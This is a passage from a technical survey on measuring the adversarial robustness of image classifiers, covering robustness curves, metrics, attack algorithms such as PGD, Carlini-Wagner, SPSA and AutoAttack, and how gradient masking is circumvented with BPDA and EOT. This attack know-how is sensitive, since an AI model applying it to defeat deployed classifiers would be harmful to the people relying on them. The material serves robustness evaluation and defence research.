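Adversarial training uses perturbed images that an attack finds during training. Margin regularisation rewards a network for keeping its decision boundaries far from the training images. Of the four robust methods, adversarial training ranked first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers, and much weaker than current robust models, but the rankings reversed at perturbation budgets well within the usual range.

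Dong, Fu and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), testing 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They too found that rankings depended on the budget, and also on the number of steps the attack took. On CIFAR-10, a network trained by TRADES did better than one with adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but worse at ε = 0.15. TRADES is a related method that adds a term to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness. These budgets are about 13 and 38 levels, both above the usual 8, and at the larger one the original label may no longer be correct for some images. At 8/255, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under an iterative gradient attack, so this reversal matters less for ordinary use than those among the small networks.

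The same benchmark shows that a median can hide differences in robust accuracy. Under that attack, a defence that compresses images before classifying them and one that combines several networks both had a median distance of 0.008, but at 8/255 the first had a robust accuracy of 3.2% and the second 12.2%.

A ranking can also change with the norm. For a linear classifier with weights w and score s(x), the distance to the decision boundary is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm and |s(x)| / ‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Switching norms therefore rescales the classifier's curve by a factor that depends on its weights, without changing the curve's shape. The two distances are equal for weights (1, 0), but the ℓ∞ distance is shorter by a factor of 1.4 for weights (0.6, 0.8). Two linear classifiers can therefore have curves that cross in one norm and not in another,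 as Risse and colleagues point out.

Curves can show that training was aimed at one budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks, one for MNIST and one for a similar collection of clothing images, bent at about 0.1, the budget used in training. They suggest that the networks may have overfitted to that threshold, with training moving the decision boundaries only just past it. Measuring robustness only at 0.1 would not show that errors rise faster at larger budgets.

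Publishing a curve over many budgets takes little more work than publishing the result for one. An attack that searches for the nearest adversarial example gives a distance for each image, and the evaluator only has to count how many distances lie below each budget ε. For attacks that work at a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on each image. Yet Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one budget.

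A measured curve is only a lower bound on R(ε), and the attack may miss more adversarial examples at some budgets or on some networks than on others. A crossing between two curves can therefore be an artefact of a weak attack. If two curves do cross at 6/255, the choice between the networks depends on how large a perturbation the user expects to face.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

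Robust accuracy divides by all test images, whereas attack success rate usually divides only by those that the network classified correctly before the attack. If A is the accuracy on unaltered images and R is the robust accuracy, then

attack success rate = (A − R) / A = 1 − R/A,

provided that images the network already got wrong stay wrong under attack.

A network can therefore lower its attack success rate by misclassifying fragile images from the start. Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 images right and an attack breaks 300 of them. The robust accuracy is 50% and the attack success rate is 37.5%. If the network had misclassified 200 of those 300 images without any attack, the robust accuracy would still be 50%, but the attack success rate would fall to 100 out of 600, or 16.7%.

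*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports attack success rate and robust accuracy for several CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. A network with standard adversarial training classified 84.2% of unaltered images and 49.4% of attacked images correctly, for an attack success rate of 41.3%. The success rate was 14.8% against a network trained to permit proofs of its robustness. But that network classified 35.9% of unaltered images correctly, so its robust accuracy was about 31%. It therefore appears much more robust than the first network when measured by attack success rate, but much less robust when measured by robust accuracy.

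Readers can also use the formula to check published figures. For an ImageNet network in the same paper, an accuracy of 24.77% and a robust accuracy of 12.76% imply a success rate of 48.5%, but the table lists 77.73%. The mismatch probably comes from different budgets, since the appendix gives 4/255 for the robust accuracy, half the value in the table's caption.

Targeted attacks try to produce one particular wrong label. Dong and colleagues divide their targeted successes by all test images, not only those classified correctly. A targeted attack can also fail on an image but still cause an error, if the network gives a different wrong label. One minus a targeted success rate is therefore not a robust accuracy.

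### Averaging over perturbations instead of taking the worst

All the measures so far depend on the worst perturbation of each image or on the nearest adversarial example. Wang and colleagues propose averaging over random perturbations instead. The evaluator chooses a noise distribution p(x′ | x) around each input and measures

E over (x, y) of E over x′ from p(x′ | x) of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y },

which is the error rate on randomly perturbed inputs. If the noise never leaves the perturbation set, this average cannot exceed the adversarial risk, because an average is never larger than the maximum.

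The main argument for this statistic is that many perturbations are not chosen by an adversary. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. One network might withstand every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans but fail under half of the random perturbations on the other 20%, so it would misdiagnose 10% of noisy scans. Another might withstand every perturbation on far fewer scans but answer correctly under 95% of random perturbations overall, so it would misdiagnose 5%. The second network would misdiagnose fewer patients, although its robust accuracy is lower.

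Average-case error is also much easier to estimate. The evaluator can draw one random perturbation per test image and count the errors, with no search that might fail. The result is an unbiased estimate, like ordinary test error.

Its weakness is that it reveals almost nothing about deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and tested them with uniform random noise and with an iterative gradient attack, both at a budget of roughly 8/255:

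| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, random noise | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 92.2% | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 88.1% | 88.1% | 40.1% |

The adversarially trained network ranks last under random noise but first under attack. As in the previous section's Gaussian example, the effects of random changes to many coordinates largely cancel, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up.

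The average also depends on the noise the evaluator chooses. When Wang and colleagues made the noise about three times as large, the accuracy of the standard network fell from 89.4% to 57.6%. They present the average as a complement to adversarial risk. It suits faulty sensors and poor lighting, where the evaluator knows something about how the perturbations arise, but it is the wrong measure when someone chooses the perturbations to cause errors.

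### The canary audit: comparing different populations

Robust accuracy can also hide a group of especially vulnerable images, since it counts an image that fails at 1/255 the same as one that fails at 8/255. Jung and Szyller propose exposing such weaknesses with canaries, which are training images that the auditor deliberately mislabels.

In their main experiment, they picked 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, that seemed to lie close to a decision boundary. For each training image, they took the difference between the scores of the true class and the runner-up class, subtracted an estimate of how much an attacker could reduce it, and chose the images with the lowest results. They relabelled each of these images, called canaries, as its runner-up class. After adversarial training on the altered data, the network gave the planted label to 337 of the canaries (67.4%). An attack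 with perturbations limited to 8/255 then moved 91.1% of these 337 images back to their true labels. The ordinary attack success rate, on test images that the same network classified correctly, was 36.8%.

Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses. But the two percentages describe different populations and different events. The canaries are training images chosen because they lie close to a boundary, while the test images are an ordinary sample. Before the attack, the network classifies every test image correctly and misclassifies every canary in the count. The attack on a canary then makes the network's answer correct. Under the corrupted-instance definition, that canary was already an error, so its "recovery" adds nothing to the adversarial risk.

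A control experiment in the paper's appendix separates some of these differences. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with a training image of the same class and a similar closeness score, and left its label unchanged. The network still classified 119 of these 500 controls as their runner-up class. The attack moved 118 of these (99.2%) back to their true labels, with an average perturbation of 2.8 levels, compared with 3.9 for the canaries. High recovery therefore also occurs without a planted label, for naturally misclassified images near a boundary. Jung and Szyller accept that planting mainly makes this starting state more common.

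The gap between 36.8% and 91.1% is therefore not evidence that standard evaluation underestimates the risk on ordinary inputs by a similar amount. An evaluator interested in the most vulnerable inputs can report directly how many correctly classified test images fail at 1/255 or 2/255. These figures come from the small-perturbation end of the robustness curve and are measured on the same population as the headline accuracy.

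Comparisons between defences in the audit also depend on the denominator. Among canaries that had taken on their planted labels, recovery was 91.1% for standard adversarial training, 88.6% for MART, a variant that emphasises misclassified examples, and 64.3% for TRADES, so TRADES looks by far the strongest on this measure. These canaries made up 67.4%, 80.6% and 98.0% of the total respectively. As a share of all 500 canaries, recovery was therefore 61%, 71% and 63%, which leaves TRADES with no advantage over standard adversarial training.

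## Searching for the worst perturbation: the attack algorithms

Attack algorithms approximately solve one of two optimisation problems. Fixed-budget attacks search for the inner maximum, the highest loss within distance ε of an image. Minimum-norm attacks search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Either kind can also address the other problem, since a minimum-norm attack gives a result for every budget, and rerunning a fixed-budget attack at smaller and smaller budgets gives a distance.

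### Trading length against loss

Szegedy and colleagues started from the minimum-norm problem in 2013. For an image x and a chosen wrong label t, they wanted the shortest perturbation r such that the network labels x + r as t and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. A label changes abruptly, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

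c·‖r‖₂ + loss(x + r, t),

where the loss is low when the network gives t a high probability. A large constant c keeps the perturbation short but may leave the label unchanged. A small c changes the label at the price of a longer perturbation. The attack solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the shortest perturbation that works. The solver is L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that estimates curvature from recent gradients and can respect bounds on the pixel values.

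This method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the solver can stop in a dip that is not the deepest. The method is also slow because every image needs a complete optimisation for each value of c.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues gave up the search for the shortest perturbation in exchange for speed. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget:

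x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(x, y)).

Each pixel value moves by exactly ε, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this step is the best possible attack. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with a positive score meaning the correct class. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each δᵢ is at most ε in size, so each term is at least −ε|wᵢ|, a limit it reaches when δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ). The lowest achievable score is then s(x) − ε‖w‖₁. Any loss that falls as the score rises has a gradient that is a negative multiple of w, so the sign of the gradient is −sign(w) and the one-step attack reaches this minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, whose error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

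The earlier Gaussian example in 100 coordinates shows how much the direction of the perturbation matters. At a budget of 0.2, the sign attack lowers the sum by 20 and raises the error to 15.9%, whereas random shifts of the same size raise it only to about 0.16%. The total of the random shifts has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 × √100 = 2, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only from 10 to √104, about 10.2. Even the best of 1,000 random sign patterns typically lowers the sum by only about 6.5, for an error rate of about 1%.

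The gradient of a curved function at x describes the function only near x. Suppose an image has a single pixel, the budget is 0.1, and the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest other score) after a change δ is (δ − 0.03)(δ − 0.07). The margin is positive at δ = 0 and falls as δ increases, so the sign attack raises the pixel by the full 0.1. By then the margin has returned to its starting value, so the attack fails, even though any δ between 0.03 and 0.07 would have caused an error.

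Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at boundaries, and one can count the pieces that a straight line crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that lines from an image towards its one-step adversarial example cross significantly more pieces than lines in random directions. The one-step attack therefore relies on linearity in a direction where the network is less linear than in random ones. It still works well at small budgets, where the loss is often close enough to linear.

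### Repeated linearisation and the margin loss

DeepFool, the 2015 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeatedly applies the linear solution. For a linear score f with gradient w, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is −f(x)·w/‖w‖₂². DeepFool treats the network as linear at the current point, moves to where the boundary would be under that approximation, computes a new gradient there and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary. In the one-pixel example, it moves to 0.021, then to 0.0286, and approaches the true boundary at 0.03.

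With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest boundary, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the correct class leads "dog" by 1 point and "ship" by 2, but the difference in scores changes four times as fast in the direction of "ship". The boundary with "ship" is then estimated to be half as far away as the boundary with "dog", so the attack steps towards "ship". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the algorithm as greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. It stops at the first boundary it crosses and does not look for a nearer one.

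Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the penalty method and asked which loss it should use. They compared seven and found the best results with a margin computed from the logits z:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − zₜ, 0 ).

The second term is positive until the target t has the highest logit, then zero. The optimization then only reduces the size of the perturbation. On MNIST with random targets, this loss produced perturbations with an average ℓ2 norm of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Attacks using a similar margin computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44% of the images.

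Attack objectives that use probabilities perform badly because probabilities saturate. Carlini and Wagner found that logits change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, whereas the gradient of the target's probability was around 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one. A constant c large enough to move the search off the starting point is then about half a million times too large near the adversarial example, where the probability term outweighs the term that keeps the perturbation small.

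They also removed the bounds on pixel values by writing each altered value as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any real wᵢ, and searching over w. The resulting attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had limited earlier attacks to a 0.5% success rate. But the attacks need a lot of computation. In the comparison of losses, the search for c took 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target.

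### Many small steps inside the budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated attacks as attempts to solve the inner maximum and adopted projected gradient descent (PGD) for the purpose. Under an ℓ∞ budget it has four steps:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
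3. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point.

An image counts as robust only if the attack fails from every starting point. In the one-pixel example, an attack that starts at the original value and moves in steps of 0.02 reaches the error region on its second step.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss, because it can get stuck at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, though they accepted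 that isolated ones might exist.

Longer searches nevertheless found more errors in the MNIST network that they had trained against PGD, at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sign attack | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

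Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten points.

Longer runs probably help partly because they can cover more distance. Crossing the perturbation set from one side to the other takes 2ε, or 16 pixel levels at a budget of 8/255. Seven steps of 2 levels cover at most 14 levels, while 20 steps can cover 40. On MNIST, the crossing distance is 0.6, and 40 steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.4.

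### Searching without gradients

All the attacks described so far need a usable gradient. Some networks have none, for example because they process the image with an operation that has no derivative. Uesato and colleagues attacked such networks with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method from 1992 that estimates the gradient from the outputs alone.

SPSA draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1, one for each pixel value, and computes the loss L at x + hv and x − hv for a small h. Its estimate of gradient entry i is

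[ L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ] / (2h·vᵢ).

If the loss is nearly linear over that distance, the difference divided by 2h is the sum of gⱼvⱼ over all pixel values, where g is the true gradient. Dividing by vᵢ leaves gᵢ plus a term ±gⱼ for every other pixel value j. These extra terms are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average out over many draws. The attack averages a batch of estimates, takes a step and projects back into the perturbation set, as PGD does. Uesato and colleagues used the logit margin as the loss.

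Because h is finite, SPSA measures how the loss changes over a short distance, so it can work where ripples or flat spots make the exact gradient misleading. However, it takes a lot of computation. For a CIFAR-10 image whose gradient entries have similar sizes, the noise in one draw is about √3,071, or 55, times as large as the entry being estimated, and each draw requires two evaluations of the network. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero, but they thought the choice of gradient-free method was fairly unimportant.

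### AutoAttack

By 2020, evaluators could choose among many attacks, each with settings that affected the result. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed combination called AutoAttack, with the same settings for every network. It has four parts:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, since PGD's results depend heavily on that choice.
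- APGD on a targeted loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), once for each of nine wrong classes. It covers networks on which cross-entropy fails.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also against nine targets. Like DeepFool it linearises the network repeatedly, but it keeps pulling the search back towards the original image and can restart from random points. It pursues a different objective from APGD and so succeeds on different images.
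- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 evaluations of the network. It needs no gradients and works when they are useless.

APGD begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. In a run of 100 steps it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. Each halving narrows the search, which resumes from the best point so far.

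The DLR loss corrects a problem of scale. Take the logits 2, 1 and −1 for "cat", "dog" and "ship", and multiply them all by 20. The network's answers stay the same for every image, but the probability of "cat" becomes so close to 1 that a computer working in 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can vanish. DLR divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

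DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

It equals −1/3 before and after the multiplication. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% of images correctly classified, and APGD with targeted DLR left 41.16%.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so the evaluation does not depend on any single attack working well. Across the networks tested, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four. The largest gaps for the others were 89 points for APGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. One network kept its full 79.28% accuracy under FAB, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44% and all four together cut it to 18.50%.

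Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 without a random component, 48 had a lower robust accuracy than their papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, far more computation than AutoAttack needs. Nine evaluations of randomised defences also gave lower robust accuracy than reported. AutoAttack was not tailored to any particular defence, so these overestimates are failures of routine testing.

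The networks trained by Mądry and colleagues held up well. On released versions with nearly the same ordinary accuracy as the originals, AutoAttack measured robust accuracy of 44.04% for CIFAR-10 and 88.50% for MNIST, both less than two points below the 2017 figures. The CIFAR-10 result supports their conjecture about gradient attacks. On MNIST, however, the strongest single attack in AutoAttack was the gradient-free Square Attack, which reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both APGD attacks reduced it only to 90.57%.

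### RobustBench

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It restricts the kinds of model it admits to keep out defences that merely disable gradient-based attacks. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard listed two figures for each of more than 120 defences: its accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The second figure matters because designers can tune a defence, deliberately or not, to survive AutoAttack's four fixed attacks.

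The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation had a robust accuracy of 59.53% at 8/255. The record was 73.71% in 2024, and the highest figure in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is 75.28%. On ImageNet at 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% for the one model they tested. By July 2026, the best of ten models tested by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers* reached 53.9% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images.

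### Measuring the attacks themselves

Papers that introduce an attack usually show it beating earlier ones, but they differ in the models, software and amount of computation they use. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same 2,000 passes through the network per image. Each gradient step takes a forward pass to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps.

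They score each attack on its whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. For every image, they take the shortest distance that any of the attacks found, and these distances give a reference curve. An attack's optimality is

(A·ε₀ − area under its own curve) / (A·ε₀ − area under the reference curve),

where A is the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. If A is 100%, ε₀ is 10 levels and the areas are 5 and 4, the optimality is 5/6, or 83%. A score of 100% means that no attack in the pool found a shorter perturbation for any image. It does not mean that none exists.

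On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the two best attacks were versions of APGD, which scored 97.6% and 97.5%. The one-step sign attack scored 62.9%, and one implementation of DeepFool scored 46.8%. None of the 102 attacks reached 100%, which is a reason to combine attacks. Nearly all the leading attacks discarded or rescaled the gradient's magnitude, and none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

The software mattered as much as the algorithm. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in a widely used library. The library defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, two versions of APGD scored 97% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the better one used the DLR loss by default and the other used cross-entropy. A report that names only "APGD" therefore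 omits settings that can greatly change the result.

Scionis and colleagues used the same score to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the block of passes with the largest gain in average optimality per pass, up to a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They chose the combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. Each combination produces a complete robustness curve, of which AutoAttack gives only one point.

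At the usual budgets and with 12,000 passes, the combinations found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 test models under ℓ2, and robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet model, it fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack therefore remains a good choice for the most common test, ℓ∞ at 8/255 or 4/255, but it appears to miss more errors under ℓ2. The combinations contain only gradient-based attacks, so they lack the protection that Square Attack gives when gradients are useless.

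### Choosing the loss, steps and restarts

Changing an attack's loss often strengthens it more than refining its steps. Across 43 models in Croce and Hein's study, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the logit margin. Replacing it with APGD lowered these averages by only about one point each. Aiming at specific wrong classes can also strengthen an attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack beat the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models, in some cases by 12 points. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better.

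A fixed number of passes can be divided between longer runs and more restarts. In the ℓ∞ combinations built by Scionis and colleagues, restarts received 1,800 of the first 4,000 passes but 8,700 of the full 12,000. Single runs of the main attacks stayed at 700 to 1,000 passes, or about 350 to 500 steps, which suggests that further computation is better used on a new starting point once a run is that long. Under this norm, tripling the total passes raised average optimality on the test models only from 99.29% to 99.57%.

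Robust networks take more computation to test because AutoAttack stops on an image once one attack succeeds. An image that survives every attack takes about 9,700 passes: 200 for APGD on cross-entropy, 1,800 for the targeted runs, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues recorded averages from under 200 passes per image, for networks that almost always failed, to 7,566 for one with a robust accuracy of 77.1%.

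To save computation, they suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because further passes can only lower the new defence's curve. This works for ranking models under a fixed procedure, but it does not prove that the new defence has the higher adversarial risk, since a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve even further.

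## Finding out when the attack has failed and the network is not robust

High robust accuracy can mean that a network is robust or that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Researchers who re-tested published defences between 2018 and 2020 usually found that the original attacks had missed such examples.

### Surrogate risk and obscurity

Write a(x, y) for the altered input that an attack a returns for an input x with label y. Uesato and colleagues define the surrogate adversarial risk of a network f against this attack as

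L̂(f, a) = E[ loss(f(a(x, y)), y) ].

The average loss under attack, L̂(f, a), can never exceed the adversarial risk, L(f). The altered version of each input x belongs to the perturbation set of x, so its loss is at most the largest loss in that set. Averaging over all inputs gives this inequality.

The difference L(f) − L̂(f, a) is the network's obscurity to the attack. With the zero-one loss, it is the share of inputs for which an error exists within the budget but the attack finds none.

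On a test set, the measured error under attack equals the adversarial risk, minus the obscurity, plus a sampling error that can be positive or negative. Ordinary test error differs from the ordinary risk only by sampling error. More test images reduce the sampling error but not the obscurity, which can only make the network look more robust than it is.

Computing the obscurity to an attack a exactly requires knowing the adversarial risk, but a stronger attack b gives a lower bound of L̂(f, b) − L̂(f, a). Evaluators can also combine attacks by keeping the most harmful result for each image. If two attacks each break 40% of all images, including 25% that both break, together they break 55%, which is still a lower bound on the risk. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend reporting this combined figure instead of a separate average for each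 attack.

Apart from sampling error, only a mistake in the evaluation can make the measured error higher than the true risk. For example, a programming error might let the attack exceed its budget, or the evaluator might count a randomised network's chance errors as successful attacks.

### Overfitting to an attack

Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of LeNet, a small MNIST network, with two attacks. One was the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The other used the fact that many networks are exactly linear within a region around each image. Inside that region, a set of linear inequalities defines the points where another class scores higher than the original one, and linear programming finds the nearest such point.

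With a budget of 20 brightness levels, L-BFGS found adversarial examples for 1.32% of test images and linear programming found them for 7.15%. LeNet's obscurity to L-BFGS was therefore at least 5.8 percentage points. The one-step sign attack found one adversarial example among 10,000 images. The 7.15% figure is a lower bound on the share of images with adversarial examples, because the linear program searched one region per image and tried only the class with the second-highest score.

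Bastani and colleagues then trained the network further on the adversarial examples from each attack. The table gives the share of test images on which each attack succeeded after two rounds:

| Further training | Measured by L-BFGS | Measured by linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| On L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| On linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on L-BFGS examples removed a quarter of the errors that L-BFGS could find, but less than 3% of those that linear programming could find. An evaluator who trained and tested with L-BFGS would have reported a clear improvement where there was almost none. The network had overfitted to the attack. Training on linear-programming examples helped under both measures.

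Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2015. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step adversarial examples and then measured its robustness with both the one-step attack and DeepFool. The one-step attack exaggerated the benefit of the training and missed an early loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. It is easy to produce. For example, rounding a network's output probabilities to 0 and 1 changes none of its answers but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

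*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. All nine papers argued for white-box robustness without proving it. Seven defences relied on gradient masking, and the attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients* circumvented six of these completely and one partially.

One cause of masking is saturation, as in defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, then removes the division. If the temperature was 100, the logits become 100 times as large. The probabilities then round to 0 or 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes, so a sign attack leaves the image unchanged. Scaling the logits does not move the decision boundaries, so every adversarial example remains. Carlini and Wagner's attacks worked because they computed the loss from the logits.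 The DLR loss in AutoAttack also avoids the vanishing gradient.

Other defences include a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a tiny change to the pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a step such as JPEG compression, whose output closely resembles its input, the approximation can be "output equals input".

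On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, thermometer encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 50% alone and 80% with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone achieved about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The combined network had been trained against a weak attack devised by the encoding's designers and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

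Gradients can also vanish or explode in a long computation, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. Over 100 steps, scaling the gradient by 0.8 at each step shrinks it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and scaling it by 1.2 makes it about 80 million times as large. PixelDefend, which repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more typical of the training data, has this problem. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the procedure and reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

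Randomness can also make an attack fail. One ImageNet defence resizes each image to a random size and pads it with a random border before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one size and border may be wrong for the next. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of size and border combinations, measured an accuracy of 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step and averaged the gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). This works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws.

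Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year, partly with the gradient-free attack SPSA:

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
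| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

Uesato and colleagues measured the 75% for PixelDefend on their own version of the defence, using a transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples for another network and tries them on the defended one. The 46% that Athalye and colleagues quote comes from PixelDefend's designers. Uesato's and Athalye's groups used different methods, but their final figures nearly agree.

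The denoising network was an ordinary differentiable network placed in front of the classifier and did not mask gradients, but its designers had made their adversarial examples for the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues instead ran PGD on the two networks together. The denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks by people who did not know the defence, so it did offer some protection against such attackers.

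Adversarial training was the exception in both studies. SPSA did worse than PGD against it, leaving 51% of images correctly classified compared with 47%. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

By 2020, nearly every paper that proposed a defence included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the measured robustness of all of them. Almost all had already survived an adaptive attack by their designers. The stronger attacks required no new techniques, and most were simpler than those in the original papers.

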